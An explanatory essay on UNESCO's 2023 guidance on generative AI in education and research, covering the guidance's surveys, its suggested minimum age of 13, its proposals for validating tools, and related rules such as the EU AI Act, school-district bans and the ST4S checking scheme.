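# UNESCO's 2023 Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research

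## Origins of the guidance and the 2023 survey of schools and universities

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has more than 190 member states. It can set out common principles, collect data and publish advice, but it cannot tell its members how to run schools. On 7 September 2023 it published its first global advice on generative AI in schools, universities and research, the 44-page *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* by Fengchun Miao and Wayne Holmes (2023). Miao was a UNESCO official and Holmes a researcher at University College London. They wrote mainly for governments, and urge them to regulate the tools and check them before schools adopt them. They also propose a minimum age of at least 13 for children who talk to a chatbot on their own.

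Generative AI produces new text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request, using patterns learned from a very large amount of existing material. Stefania Giannini, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Education, compared it with web search in *Generative AI and the future of education* (2023). She wrote that a search engine ranks pages made largely by people, while a chatbot generates a single answer, which looks more authoritative because it is the only one.

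### From ChatGPT to the guidance

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the school year in much of the world. Pupils could now get a passable essay within seconds. Teachers set essays partly to train pupils' thinking and partly to see it, and they could no longer be sure whose work they were reading. Giannini, a linguist and university professor, had long held that teaching people to write is among the best ways to teach them to think critically. She wrote that generative AI made her question this, though she still believed it. Examinations also looked vulnerable, because AI systems were doing very well on tests that most people had thought were resistant to AI, including those that qualify doctors, engineers and lawyers.

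The speed with which chatbots reached classrooms astonished her most. She wrote that in most countries a new textbook needed far more time and many more authorisations than a chatbot, which often needed none. She could think of few other technologies that companies had rolled out to children within weeks of developing them. Her complaint helps explain why Miao and Holmes devoted so much of the guidance to regulation, though many teachers in 2023 would have been satisfied with brief advice on homework.

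UNESCO could build on several earlier texts, including the 2019 Beijing Consensus on AI and education and a 2021 guide for policy-makers. The most important was the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the member states adopted in November 2021. *International Day of Education 2025 dedicated to AI*, a notice from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, calls it the first global standard-setting framework on the subject. The Recommendation starts from human rights and dignity, derives principles such as fairness, privacy and human oversight, and applies them to policy areas including education and research. The guidance adopts the Recommendation's human-centred approach, the principle that AI should serve and extend human abilities under human control. But the Recommendation predates ChatGPT by a year and does not address practical questions for schools,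 such as whether 12-year-olds may use a chatbot.

On 25 May 2023, UNESCO held an online meeting of more than 40 ministers, which UN Geneva's *UNESCO unveils new AI roadmap for classrooms* describes as the first global meeting of education ministers on generative AI. The ministers compared their policies and plans. Some warned that students would encounter false or biased information. They also discussed how to fit the tools into curricula and examinations, and many stressed the role of teachers. UNESCO announced at the meeting that it was preparing policy guidelines on generative AI and descriptions of the AI skills that students and teachers should have. It planned to launch all of them at its Digital Learning Week in Paris from 4 to 7 September.

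UNESCO released the guidance on the last day of the event, as planned, but the two sets of skills, which it calls competency frameworks, were delayed until 2024. According to Beijing Normal University's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, a summary of the document, Miao and Holmes were responding to tools that changed faster than many countries could adapt their rules. This left users' privacy unprotected and institutions unprepared to check the tools they were adopting.

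### What kind of document it is

The guidance has six parts. Miao and Holmes first explain what generative AI is and how it works, then discuss the controversies around it, such as unequal access and the use of people's material without their consent. The third part covers regulation, including seven steps for governments. In the fourth they propose a wider policy framework for education and research, and in the fifth they suggest how teachers, learners and researchers might use the tools. The short last part covers the longer-term future.

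The guidance has lower standing than the 2021 Recommendation. Governments negotiate the text of a UNESCO recommendation and adopt it at the General Conference, and UNESCO later asks them to report on what they have done about it, although it is not a treaty and no court enforces it. No government voted on the guidance. It carries UNESCO's usual notice that the ideas and opinions in it are those of the authors, are not necessarily UNESCO's and do not commit the organisation. It would therefore be wrong to say that the world's governments had agreed on its minimum age of 13, which UN DESA accurately calls a "suggestion".

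In practice the guidance is UNESCO's advice, so one shouldn't give the notice too much weight either. UNESCO commissioned the guidance, launched it at its own event, published it in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Arabic, and has pointed governments to it ever since. UNESCO could still disown any sentence of it without breaking a commitment.

### The survey of May 2023

At the ministers' meeting, UNESCO also presented the results of its survey of more than 450 schools and universities. Fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI, a figure often cited alongside the guidance.

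UNESCO found the schools partly through its Associated Schools Network, a worldwide network of schools that have chosen to work with UNESCO on its themes. In a letter titled *Survey on institutional polices and guidance*, Julie Saito, the network's international coordinator, asked the national coordinators to pass a link on to the schools in their countries. One leader or teacher at each school was to fill in the form, which had fewer than ten questions and took three or four minutes. The deadline was Friday 19 May, six days before the ministers met, and Saito wrote that UNESCO would share the results at that meeting. The letter concerns schools only and does not explain how UNESCO reached the universities.

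The 450 institutions in UNESCO's survey were not a random sample of the world's schools and universities. The schools belonged to a network that they had chosen to join, a national coordinator had to forward the letter, and someone at the school had to care enough to answer by the deadline. A larger sample gathered in the same way would have had the same defect. A random sample of 450 would have been large enough to estimate a share of 10% with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

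It is harder to say whether the survey result is too high or too low. Schools with ties to UNESCO are probably better connected than most, and people who answer a survey about ChatGPT are probably more interested in it than most, so their institutions would be expected to have more policies than the average school. However, a teacher may mistakenly report that a school has no policy because they don't know about a document in the head's office. The result also depends on the mix of schools and universities in the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of schools and 20% of universities had guidance. A sample with four schools to every university would give 8%, and one with equal numbers would give 12.5%.

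The broad finding is still believable. ChatGPT had been out for less than six months, so most institutions were unlikely to have written formal rules for it already. If the selection had the expected effect, the true worldwide share in May 2023 was also below 10%. However, the survey does not support using "10%" as a measurement for the world's schools or for those of any particular country.

In its January 2025 notice for the International Day of Education, UN DESA cited the May 2023 survey for its claim that only 10% of schools and universities "currently" had an official framework for AI. The survey answers were by then 20 months old, and the original figure was "fewer than 10%". UN DESA also reported in the notice that more than two-thirds of secondary pupils in high-income countries were already using generative AI to produce schoolwork. The two figures are not directly comparable, because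 one covers pupils in rich countries and the other covers a mixed group of institutions in a different period.

### The survey of governments

Miao and Holmes also draw on a separate 2023 survey, in which UNESCO asked the governments of its member states about AI in education. The guidance cites seven countries that reported AI frameworks or training programmes for teachers, and four where government agencies had examined and approved AI tools for learners with disabilities.

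Both counts are low, and Miao and Holmes use them to argue that governments have hardly begun. But UNESCO had not published the survey, so outsiders could not check it. The most important missing number is how many governments replied. Seven is about 4% of respondents if nearly all of UNESCO's members replied, but 14% if 50 did, in which case nothing is known about the rest. It is also unclear what a government had to have done to answer yes. A national course that every teacher takes and a set of slides on a ministry's website might both count as a training programme.

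The date is also unclear, because UN DESA gives what looks like the same count of seven countries but places it in 2022, alongside a count of 15 countries that had put AI into their national curricula. The seven and the four are best read as what some governments reported about themselves at around that time. They have no bearing on the 10% figure from the schools and universities, because a country can train its teachers while few of its schools have a written policy, or the reverse.

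### Universities in 2025

Two years later, nearly two-thirds of the higher education institutions in a new UNESCO survey either had guidance on the use of AI or were developing it, according to EdCentral's *UNESCO survey*, a brief notice of the findings. This looks like a large increase from the earlier figure of "fewer than 10%".

The two surveys had very different respondents. UNESCO (2025), in *Survey of UNESCO Chairs and UNITWIN Networks on AI in Higher Education*, invited answers by 16 June 2025 from the holders of UNESCO Chairs and the coordinators of UNITWIN networks. A UNESCO Chair is a professorship or research team that a university sets up by agreement with UNESCO, and UNITWIN is the companion programme for networks of universities. *UNITWIN/UNESCO Chair Holders Institutional Responses to COVID-19* reports on an earlier questionnaire sent to the programme's 793 host institutions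 in April 2020, a small number compared with the world's many thousands of universities. The programme included no schools, whereas in 2023 UNESCO had sought responses from schools through a network of them.

The respondents to the 2025 survey answered as individual academics as well as about their universities and countries, and UNESCO said it wanted their experiences, views and perceptions. It described the survey as an initial exploration, with interviews to follow. The "two-thirds of institutions" figure therefore rests on what one professor at each institution knew or believed about its rules, and EdCentral does not report how many people responded.

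The two-thirds figure in the second survey also includes universities that were still developing guidance, whereas UNESCO's 2023 survey counted only institutions that already had a policy or formal guidance. *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal*, Media and Learning's account of a 2026 OECD report, mentions a 2025 UNESCO survey in which only 19% of higher education institutions had a formal AI policy. If this is the same survey, which seems likely though Media and Learning does not name it, fewer than a third of the universities in the two-thirds figure had finished a formal policy. Some of the others may have had less formal guidance.

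The 10% from 2023 should therefore be compared with a figure closer to 19% than to two-thirds. Even that comparison is poor, because the later figure covers universities with a UNESCO connection, while the 2023 figure covers both schools and universities. Universities have almost certainly written many rules since 2023, but these two surveys are not enough to establish how many.

The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, audited every university in the United Kingdom and found that 40% had no publicly accessible AI policy, according to Times Higher Education's *University AI policies 'promise support but deliver surveillance'* (2026). Unlike a survey, the audit did not depend on which universities chose to respond, but it missed any policy that a university keeps on its internal pages.

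### Teachers without guidance in 2026

The best evidence on schools comes from the United States. Langreo (2026), in *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem*, reported on a nationally representative survey of 2,069 teachers that Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation carried out in February and March 2026. It found that 34% of teachers had received no guidance on using AI in their work and another 48% had received only informal guidance, so 82% had no formal guidance. The share of teachers with no guidance was higher for some tasks, at 58% for using AI in grading and feedback and 69% for using it in tutoring or one-to-one teaching.

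Teachers started using AI before the rules were in place. Langreo cites Education Week's research centre, which found that the share of teachers using AI at least a little rose from 34% in December 2023 to 61% in July 2025.

A written policy may not help teachers much. Constantin (2026), in *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear*, took her figures from the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly report on AI. Half of American schools had no AI policy, while four in five students were using AI for schoolwork, and only 6% of teachers called their school's policy clear. Gallup similarly found that just 18% of teachers had received anything formal. These are separate surveys, so their figures can't be subtracted from one another, but the gap between schools having a policy and teachers knowing what to do is too large to be an accident of wording. In 2023, UNESCO asked only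 whether institutions had a policy.

Some of the delay comes from schools waiting for state or federal guidance. Nick McGurk, an assistant principal at Streator Township High School in Illinois, told Langreo that his school had no formal guidance and that some teachers felt a little lost. He preferred to wait for the state board, and perhaps the federal government, because a policy written now might have to be rewritten. By May 2026, at least seven states had laws requiring school districts to draw up AI policies, and 36 education departments, including Puerto Rico's but not Illinois's, had published guidance. Louisiana's department was one of them, and Justin Wax, a junior high school principal there, said that clear rules had given his teachers more freedom because they no longer had to ask for permission. But Joseph South of ISTE+ASCD, which trains teachers, said that state guidelines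 tend to be too broad for a classroom or deal with policy when teachers need help with practice, so district leaders have to translate them for their staff.

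## The minimum age of 13

Miao and Holmes propose a minimum age in section 3.3.1 of the guidance, which lists what governments should do to regulate generative AI tools. They ask countries to carefully consider and publicly debate "the appropriate age threshold for independent conversations with" generative AI platforms, and add that the minimum should be 13. A country could therefore choose a higher threshold, such as 16, and still follow the guidance.

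An independent conversation is one that a child has alone with a chatbot. The threshold therefore applies to an 11-year-old who opens a chatbot in his bedroom, but not to a lesson in which a teacher types her 9-year-olds' questions into the chatbot and shows the answers on a whiteboard. Some cases are less clear, such as a room of 10-year-olds who each type into their own laptop while a teacher walks around.

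UNESCO described the rule differently in its launch announcement, reposted as GCED Clearinghouse's *UNESCO* (2023), where it wrote that the guidance "sets an age limit of 13" for using "AI tools" in class. That wording would rule out the whiteboard lesson but not a child's use of a chatbot in the bedroom. "AI tools" is also much broader than chatbots, and could include software that picks a pupil's next maths exercise. "Sets" is too strong, because the guidance is advice. UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* has the softer phrase "considering an age limit of 13", but it too refers to the classroom. The guidance's abstract, reproduced on the website ICTlogy, has the narrower wording of an age limit for independent conversations. The announcement is only a summary, so the text of the guidance should decide which wording is right.

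Schools and universities get a weaker instruction than governments. Miao and Holmes write that institutions should "consider" a minimum age for independent use. A head teacher who considered one and decided against it would have followed that instruction, at least in a country with no age rule of its own.

### How Miao and Holmes arrive at 13

Miao and Holmes argue that countries should restrict general-purpose generative AI tools by age because companies designed most of them for adults, and a child who uses one may come across unsuitable content or be manipulated. There was also a lot of uncertainty in 2023 about what the next versions would do. This argument for an age limit is reasonable, but it does not by itself establish what the minimum age should be.

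The age of 13 comes from ChatGPT's terms of use, which in 2023 required users to be at least 13 and users under 18 to have a parent's permission. Miao and Holmes trace the 13 to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the United States passed in 1998. They point out that the law is older than the widespread use of social media and much older than chatbots, and that many commentators find 13 too young and want legislation to raise the age to 16. They also cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as an example of a threshold of 16.

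It is odd that Miao and Holmes settle on 13, since most of what they write about the number supports a higher one. Perhaps it was the lowest age they could defend. A minimum of 12 would have been less strict than the one OpenAI already set for its users. A minimum of 16 would have needed a separate argument, which they mention but leave to the public debate they want each country to have.

### What the privacy laws regulate

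COPPA requires the companies it covers to get verifiable consent from a parent before they collect personal information from a child under 13, as ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Terms of Use (ROW)*, a commentary on OpenAI's terms, explains. The law does not set a minimum age for using a website or a chatbot, so a company can accept 9-year-olds if it gets that consent. Many companies have found it easier to exclude children under 13, and 13 has become a common minimum age as a result.

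Miao and Holmes describe COPPA as a ban on providing services to under-13s without parental permission. This is imprecise because the law concerns data collection, but the practical difference is small for a chatbot, which cannot answer a child without taking in what the child types. The Washington Examiner's *UNESCO recommends age limit of 13 for classroom artificial intelligence use* goes further and wrongly states that the law "prohibits companies and online platforms from providing services to children", leaving out both parental consent and data collection.

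The European rule is in Article 8 of the GDPR, which covers children's consent to the processing of their data by information society services (roughly, commercial online services). It applies only when a company relies on the user's consent, one of six possible legal grounds for processing personal data. A child must then be at least 16 to consent alone, and for a younger child a parent must give or authorise the consent. Each member state may lower the age by law, though not below 13. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Consent to use data on children* records that some had already taken positions on this while preparing to apply the regulation.

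The United Kingdom chose 13, in a section of its data protection law titled *Child's consent in relation to information society services* (2018). It also exempted preventive and counselling services, so the age rule does not prevent a younger child from using an online counsellor. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, explains in *What are the rules about an ISS and consent* that Article 8 does not require a service to rely on consent. A state school, for example, can often rely on its public task instead. The GDPR is therefore weaker support for 16 than Miao and Holmes suggest. It sets no general age for using social media or chatbots, and the age it does set can vary by country from 13 to 16.

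### Privacy and child development

An age threshold from privacy law may be a poor guide to when children can cope with a chatbot. A chatbot that stored nothing and never learned who was using it would avoid most of the concern behind COPPA, but a lonely 10-year-old could still come to trust it too much. Parental consent has the same limitation. The law lets parents decide what happens to a child's data, so their permission settles the privacy question, but it does not make the child harder to manipulate.

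Still, I think there are decent reasons for treating 13 as a workable line. Privacy laws also depend on a judgement about when children understand what they are dealing with, and a girl who cannot see why a company wants her address probably won't understand why a chatbot flatters her. An age that companies already use is also easier to introduce than a new one.

They are not evidence that anything changes at that age, and Miao and Holmes offer none in arguing for the threshold. A country that wanted a limit based on child development would have to find out, for instance, when pupils begin to notice invented facts or how they react to a chatbot that acts like a friend. The right age might well differ from one use to another.

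### How the press reported the age

Versions of the same Agence France-Presse (AFP) story differ on whether the guidance recommended a minimum age. In ABS-CBN's version, *UN calls for age limits for AI tools in schools*, the guidance "stopped short of recommending a minimum age" and only noted that ChatGPT's limit was 13. Gutzy Asia carried the same version under the same title. But in the version published by African Insider (2023), the guidance "recommended a minimum age of 13". The two versions are otherwise almost identical, and both quote the sentence about commentators who want the limit to be 16.

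Coverage in other outlets was also uneven. Euronews' *First guide on AI in education recommends 13 years as minimum age* puts the recommendation in its headline, but the article quotes only the call for a public debate and gives 13 as ChatGPT's minimum age. Arab News' *UNESCO seeks regulation in first guidance on GenAI use in education* (2023), which includes remarks that Giannini made to Reuters, mentions an age limit without giving the number. It also describes a 64-page report, although the published guidance has 44.

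Reporters may have received an advance copy without the sentence on the age of 13, which UNESCO then added before publication. This would fit the missing number in several reports and the different page count, although a change of layout could also explain the page count. AFP may instead have overlooked one short sentence and corrected its story later. Neither AFP version carries a correction note, and the articles quote too little of the guidance to show whether its wording changed. Only the AFP version in African Insider agrees with the published text.

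### Age checks and the chatbots' own rules

Miao and Holmes leave enforcement of the threshold to governments, which are to decide whether it is enough for users to state their own age, what providers must do to verify it, and what responsibility parents have for monitoring the conversations of children below the threshold. These decisions matter more than the choice between 13 and 14, because an 11-year-old can get past any limit if the chatbot accepts whatever birth date the user enters. Stricter checks have a drawback too. A company that asks for identity documents has to ask adults for them as well, so it collects more personal data to apply a limit that came from a privacy law.

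ChatGPT's age rule has barely changed. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January 2026, users must be at least 13 "or the minimum age required in your country", and those under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. Separate terms apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Because the rule refers to national minimums, the debates that Miao and Holmes asked for could have some effect, since a country that required a higher age would presumably change the rule for its users. ConductAtlas objects that OpenAI leaves enforcement to users and parents.

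OpenAI has since gone beyond asking for a birth date. In January 2026 it began to roll out a system that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18, according to Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*. Users who gave their age as under 18 already got extra safeguards against sensitive or harmful content, and the system is meant to find minors who did not. However, it only separates minors from adults, so it does not establish whether a minor is under 13 and too young to use ChatGPT at all. Anthropic avoids this problem by barring everyone under 18 from Claude, and was developing ways to detect and disable the accounts of younger users, according to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev.

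Google has moved in the other direction. In April 2025 it emailed parents that children under 13 would soon be able to use its chatbot Gemini through Family Link, its parental control system, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025). Google says on its help page for parents that a parent must first switch Gemini on, gets an email when the child starts using it, and can switch it off at any time. Google has added filters for minors, including some meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person, but warns that the filters are not perfect. It does not offer this access in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

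Gemini for younger children shows that a product can meet a privacy rule and still allow what UNESCO's threshold was meant to prevent. COPPA requires parental permission, and Google also makes its setting for keeping a record of activity unavailable to under-13s. But a child can use a "supervised" account without an adult in the room. Google advises parents to explore the tool with their child and to explain that Gemini is not a friend or someone to tell secrets to. An 8-year-old whose parents turn it on and leave her to use it alone is having the kind of conversation for which Miao and Holmes wanted a minimum age of 13.

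### Age rules in schools

China's Ministry of Education drew a similar distinction in guidelines it issued in May 2025. Primary school pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, but teachers may use it in class to support their teaching. The ministry divides pupils by stage of schooling instead of by age, and it may have arrived at this rule independently of UNESCO.

The two largest school districts in the United States went further in September 2026. On 2 September, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from 2-K, its programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The policy affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). It makes exceptions for assistive technology for pupils with disabilities,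 for multilingual learners and for career programmes such as computer science. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

High school students in New York get two 45-minute lessons on AI, and up to 50,000 of them can take part in five pilots under the direct supervision of a trained teacher. Students use Quill, a tool for reading and writing practice, for no more than 15 minutes a week. The city prohibits companion chatbots in every grade.

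New York openly bases its case on child development. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* argues that generative AI can interfere with the human interaction and hands-on learning that younger children need. At the press conference, Mayor Zohran Mamdani compared AI with kitchen work, saying that a 6-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove safely (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026, transcript). He also said he had not seen a study showing benefits for elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit. The lack of good studies is a fair reason to wait, but it does not show that AI harms 12-year-olds or that ninth grade is the right time to start. The city has set up a coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts to assess the policy, and its recommendations are due in April 2027.

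The moratorium is stricter but narrower than UNESCO's threshold. Under the guidance, a 14-year-old in eighth grade is old enough to talk to a chatbot alone, but in a New York classroom he generally may not use one even with a teacher beside him. The city's policy does not stop a 7-year-old from using Gemini at home with her parents' permission. The city does not mention UNESCO in its announcement.

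The Los Angeles school district also used to set its minimum age at 13. Students could use approved tools from that age if they had taken a lesson in digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules on responsible use, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive. The district also required school supervision, according to Dale in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, so its rule was stricter than UNESCO's minimum, which concerns children using chatbots alone. For the 2026–27 school year, the district withdrew access for students of all ages while it reviews teaching uses and safeguards. The change affects an estimated 378,000 students and surprised members of the school board. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the board's AI committee, largely agreed with it but did not expect the pause to be permanent.

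Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that both bans grew out of parents' concern about technology in schools, and that they are very difficult to carry out because companies are building generative AI into so many ordinary tools. Los Angeles uses filtering software that blocks any site or app it classes as an AI tool. Dale found that the block covers district laptops and tablets, and personal devices while a student is signed in to a district profile. The district cannot stop students from signing out and doing their schoolwork with a chatbot on their own phones.

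## Regulating the tools and checking them before schools adopt them

An age limit determines who may use a chatbot alone, but it doesn't ensure that the chatbot is good for pupils who are old enough. To address this, Miao and Holmes recommend that governments regulate the companies behind the tools and that each tool be validated both before a school adopts it and during use. Validation means checking the tool's ethical risks, its teaching value and whether it suits the pupils' age.

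### Seven steps for governments

Miao and Holmes announce six steps and then list seven, perhaps because they added one late. Governments should:

1. adopt a general data protection law, or sign up to a regional one
2. write a national AI strategy that covers the whole of government, and fund it
3. turn principles on the ethics of AI into specific rules
4. adjust or enforce copyright law so that it deals with AI-generated material
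5. make rules specifically for generative AI
6. train teachers and researchers to use the tools properly
7. hold a public debate on the long-term effects on education and research.

Only the last two of the guidance's seven steps for governments are mainly about education. An education minister can pay for teacher training, but other ministries and parliament are responsible for copyright and data protection, so the ministers who met online in May 2023 could not have carried out most of the steps themselves. Putting regulation first makes sense, because no school can negotiate with OpenAI over its training data.

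The fifth step, making rules specific to generative AI, had hardly begun anywhere. Miao and Holmes found that only China had official rules of this kind by July 2023. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act.

### Who is responsible for what

UNESCO's guidance divides responsibility for regulating generative AI among four groups. Governments should coordinate their agencies, classify tools by risk, protect personal data and set the age threshold. Providers, the companies that make the tools or build services on them, have ten duties. Schools and universities should audit the tools they use, validate them and watch for gradual effects on pupils' thinking. Individual users should know the terms they have agreed to, use the tools ethically and report unlawful ones.

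One of the ten provider duties is to build models with trustworthy data from lawful sources. Two cover output, which should contain no discriminatory content and be labelled as machine-made. Three concern openness. A provider should explain its models to regulators, state which users and purposes its tool suits, and admit the tool's limits while preventing predictable harm. The remaining four concern responsibility when things go wrong, and cover human accountability, security, a complaints system and cooperation with the authorities against unlawful use.

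The requirement on data is the hardest for providers to meet. A provider should be able to prove that its data and underlying models have lawful sources, that it respects intellectual property, and that people gave informed and explicit consent to any use of their personal information. Companies trained the large chatbots of 2023 on enormous amounts of web text, much of it about identifiable people, and it is hard to see how any of them could have produced that proof. A small company that rents its model from a large one would have to rely entirely on its supplier's assurances.

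Under the guidance, providers should explain to regulators the sources, scale and types of their training data, how they labelled the data, and the methods their models use to generate answers. This protects trade secrets better than publishing the information would, but head teachers learn nothing from it unless the regulator shares some of it with them.

Labelling works well enough for images and videos that keep their label, but much less well for homework, because a pupil can copy the text into a document without the label. Providers should also give users and the wider public a way to complain and respond to complaints promptly, though Miao and Holmes set no deadline.

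### What validation involves

Miao and Holmes want validation to start by testing whether a tool is free of bias, especially gender bias, and whether its training data represent people of different sexes, abilities, incomes, cultures and places. No tool could literally be free of bias, but a tester can measure particular differences in how it treats people. Somebody then has to decide how large a difference is tolerable.

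Young children, and some older learners, cannot give informed consent because they cannot foresee what a company might do with their conversations. Miao and Holmes call for this problem to be addressed but do not say how. Parental consent does not fully solve it, because if a teacher sets homework on the tool, a child whose parents refuse cannot do the homework. The school would need to offer an equally good alternative for the parents' consent to mean much.

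The guidance also calls for auditing a tool's output for deepfakes, false news and hate speech, and acting quickly on any that are found. It says that before approving a tool, whoever is responsible should check that it will do no predictable harm to students, teaches effectively, suits their age and ability, and follows sound teaching principles.

The guidance suggests some measures of performance. For mathematics, it suggests accuracy, or how often the tool gives the correct answer. For programming, it suggests the share of generated code that runs. These figures are easy to collect and compare, but they measure the tool's performance and not the pupil's. A chatbot could score 100% for accuracy, and a pupil who copied its solutions might still learn no algebra. The programming measure also counts code that runs but does the wrong thing.

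### An illustration: a chatbot tutor for 15-year-olds

Suppose a secondary school is considering an AI mathematics tutor for its 180 pupils aged 15. The school and its figures are invented. A small company sells the tutor, which runs on a large company's model. The pupils are above UNESCO's minimum age, so the age limit doesn't rule out the tutor unless their country has set it at 16.

The school can run several useful checks in a week. Teachers can put 200 questions from their own syllabus to the tutor. If it answers 196 correctly, it scores 98%, and its true rate probably lies between about 95% and 99%. They can then enter pupils' typical mistakes to see whether the tutor detects them, which matters more for teaching than whether it can solve the problem itself. They can also submit the same faulty working under different names and compare the help it gives, and someone can spend an afternoon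 trying to make it produce obscene content. In the same week, the school can write to parents and prepare worksheets for anyone who opts out.

Other checks depend on information that only the company can give the school, including how long it keeps pupils' conversations, who reads them, and whether anyone trains a model on them. The company also has to say when it changes the underlying model, since a test from September is worth little if the tool uses a different model in November. A small company that builds its tool on a larger company's model may not know whether the training data came from lawful sources, so a regulator with power over the larger company would have to find out.

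The school then has to establish that pupils learn from the tutor. It could randomly assign 90 pupils to the tutor and the other 90 to ordinary practice, then compare their marks in a later test without AI. A trial of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.4 standard deviations or more, enough to move an average pupil ahead of roughly 66% of the year group. An improvement half that size would still be well worth having, but the same chance of detecting it would require nearly 800 pupils in total. Testing pupils beforehand would reduce that number somewhat. Pupils without the tutor can also use a free chatbot at home, which makes the comparison less clear.

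So even a diligent school ends up with partial answers and no way to combine them into an overall judgment. Miao and Holmes give no pass mark, so the school can't tell whether 98% is good enough. They also name no body to do the testing, provide no budget and set no penalty for a provider that refuses to answer. This is the main practical objection to their account of validation, and the case of the tutor shows that it is serious.

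UNESCO's guidance leaves penalties, budgets and the tests for tools to national law. UNESCO has no regulatory powers itself, and a country has to pass laws before its regulator can demand anything, which is why the guidance's seven steps begin with legislation. This is a good reason to leave out penalties and budgets, but a less convincing one for leaving out the tests. A procedure for checking an AI mathematics tutor would work in much the same way in Kenya and Portugal, and the countries least able to design one most needed UNESCO to supply it.

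### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has since passed the sort of law that the reply depends on. Its AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses in education are deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, placing students at a level of education, and detecting cheating in tests.

An AI tutor may or may not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, depending on how it is used. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of worked examples, classes a learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use its end-of-unit reports in deciding grades. It does not class a pronunciation tool whose feedback goes only to the learner, or software that checks homework for plagiarism, as high-risk. A tutor that only set practice questions would therefore avoid the high-risk duties, but a school could trigger them by accident if it began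 counting the tutor's reports towards marks. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, an organisation that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations.

In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, the European Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

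The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, also delays the high-risk duties for the listed education uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The other new date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys, and will matter less to schools. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Some state schools could therefore keep using an unchanged grading tool for more than three years without the duties applying to it.

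The coming duties include risk management, data governance and human oversight, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Public authorities will also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act. But under *Article 43* of the Act, the provider of an educational AI system carries out the main check itself, with no outside assessor. These duties do not include checking that a tool teaches, which Miao and Holmes wanted somebody to do.

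The Act is closer to the guidance on labelling and disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, it has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system and that providers mark synthetic text, images, sound and video. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

Also since August, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the large models on which products like the tutor run. It can evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can also order the companies it supervises to explain their AI systems and give access to them, and can inspect the companies' premises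 and records, none of which a school could obtain by asking. So far the Commission has focused on other matters. In November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Checking schemes in Australia, New Zealand and England

Australia and New Zealand have something closer to the testing body that Miao and Holmes left out. Safer Technologies 4 Schools (ST4S), which began in 2019, assesses digital products for Australia's state and territory governments, its Catholic and independent schools, and New Zealand's education ministry. Education Services Australia administers it, according to *About the ST4S Assessment*. Schools get a report on what personal information a product collects, how well it meets the standards and how to reduce the risks. The New Zealand Ministry of Education's *Choosing safer technologies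 for schools and kura* adds that schools can also read reports on products that completed the assessment without earning a badge. These may be more useful than the reports on products that earned one.

The scheme added criteria for AI in June 2024 and revised them in January 2025. Safer Technologies 4 Schools (2025) requires suppliers to keep users' data out of AI training by default and to appoint an ethics lead who is independent of the developers and handles complaints. Suppliers must also test whether users can trick the tool into breaking its rules, whether personal information reaches the model, and whether the tool produces unsuitable content. In *Pilot of the New AI Module for the ST4S Framework*, the scheme also asks suppliers to make clear to young people that they are talking to an AI.

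For the invented school, this scheme would replace the afternoon spent trying to make the tool produce obscene content, and would answer most of the questions about data. It would not help with the 800-pupil trial, because the AI criteria cover security, privacy and safety but not whether pupils learn. The scheme also excludes some uses, including biometrics, student monitoring and automated enrolment ratings. Several of these overlap with the EU's high-risk list, so the school could not use the scheme to get an outside opinion on the most consequential tools.

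England's standards cover teaching in more detail but involve less checking of the tools. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), a set of product safety standards that it expanded in January 2026, is mainly for suppliers. Under the standards, an AI tutor should by default start with hints, ask the pupil to attempt a step, and show the full solution only after a real attempt. It should also record when pupils get it to do their thinking for them, and report this to teachers. Suppliers should support any claims about their products with "robust and transparent evidence".

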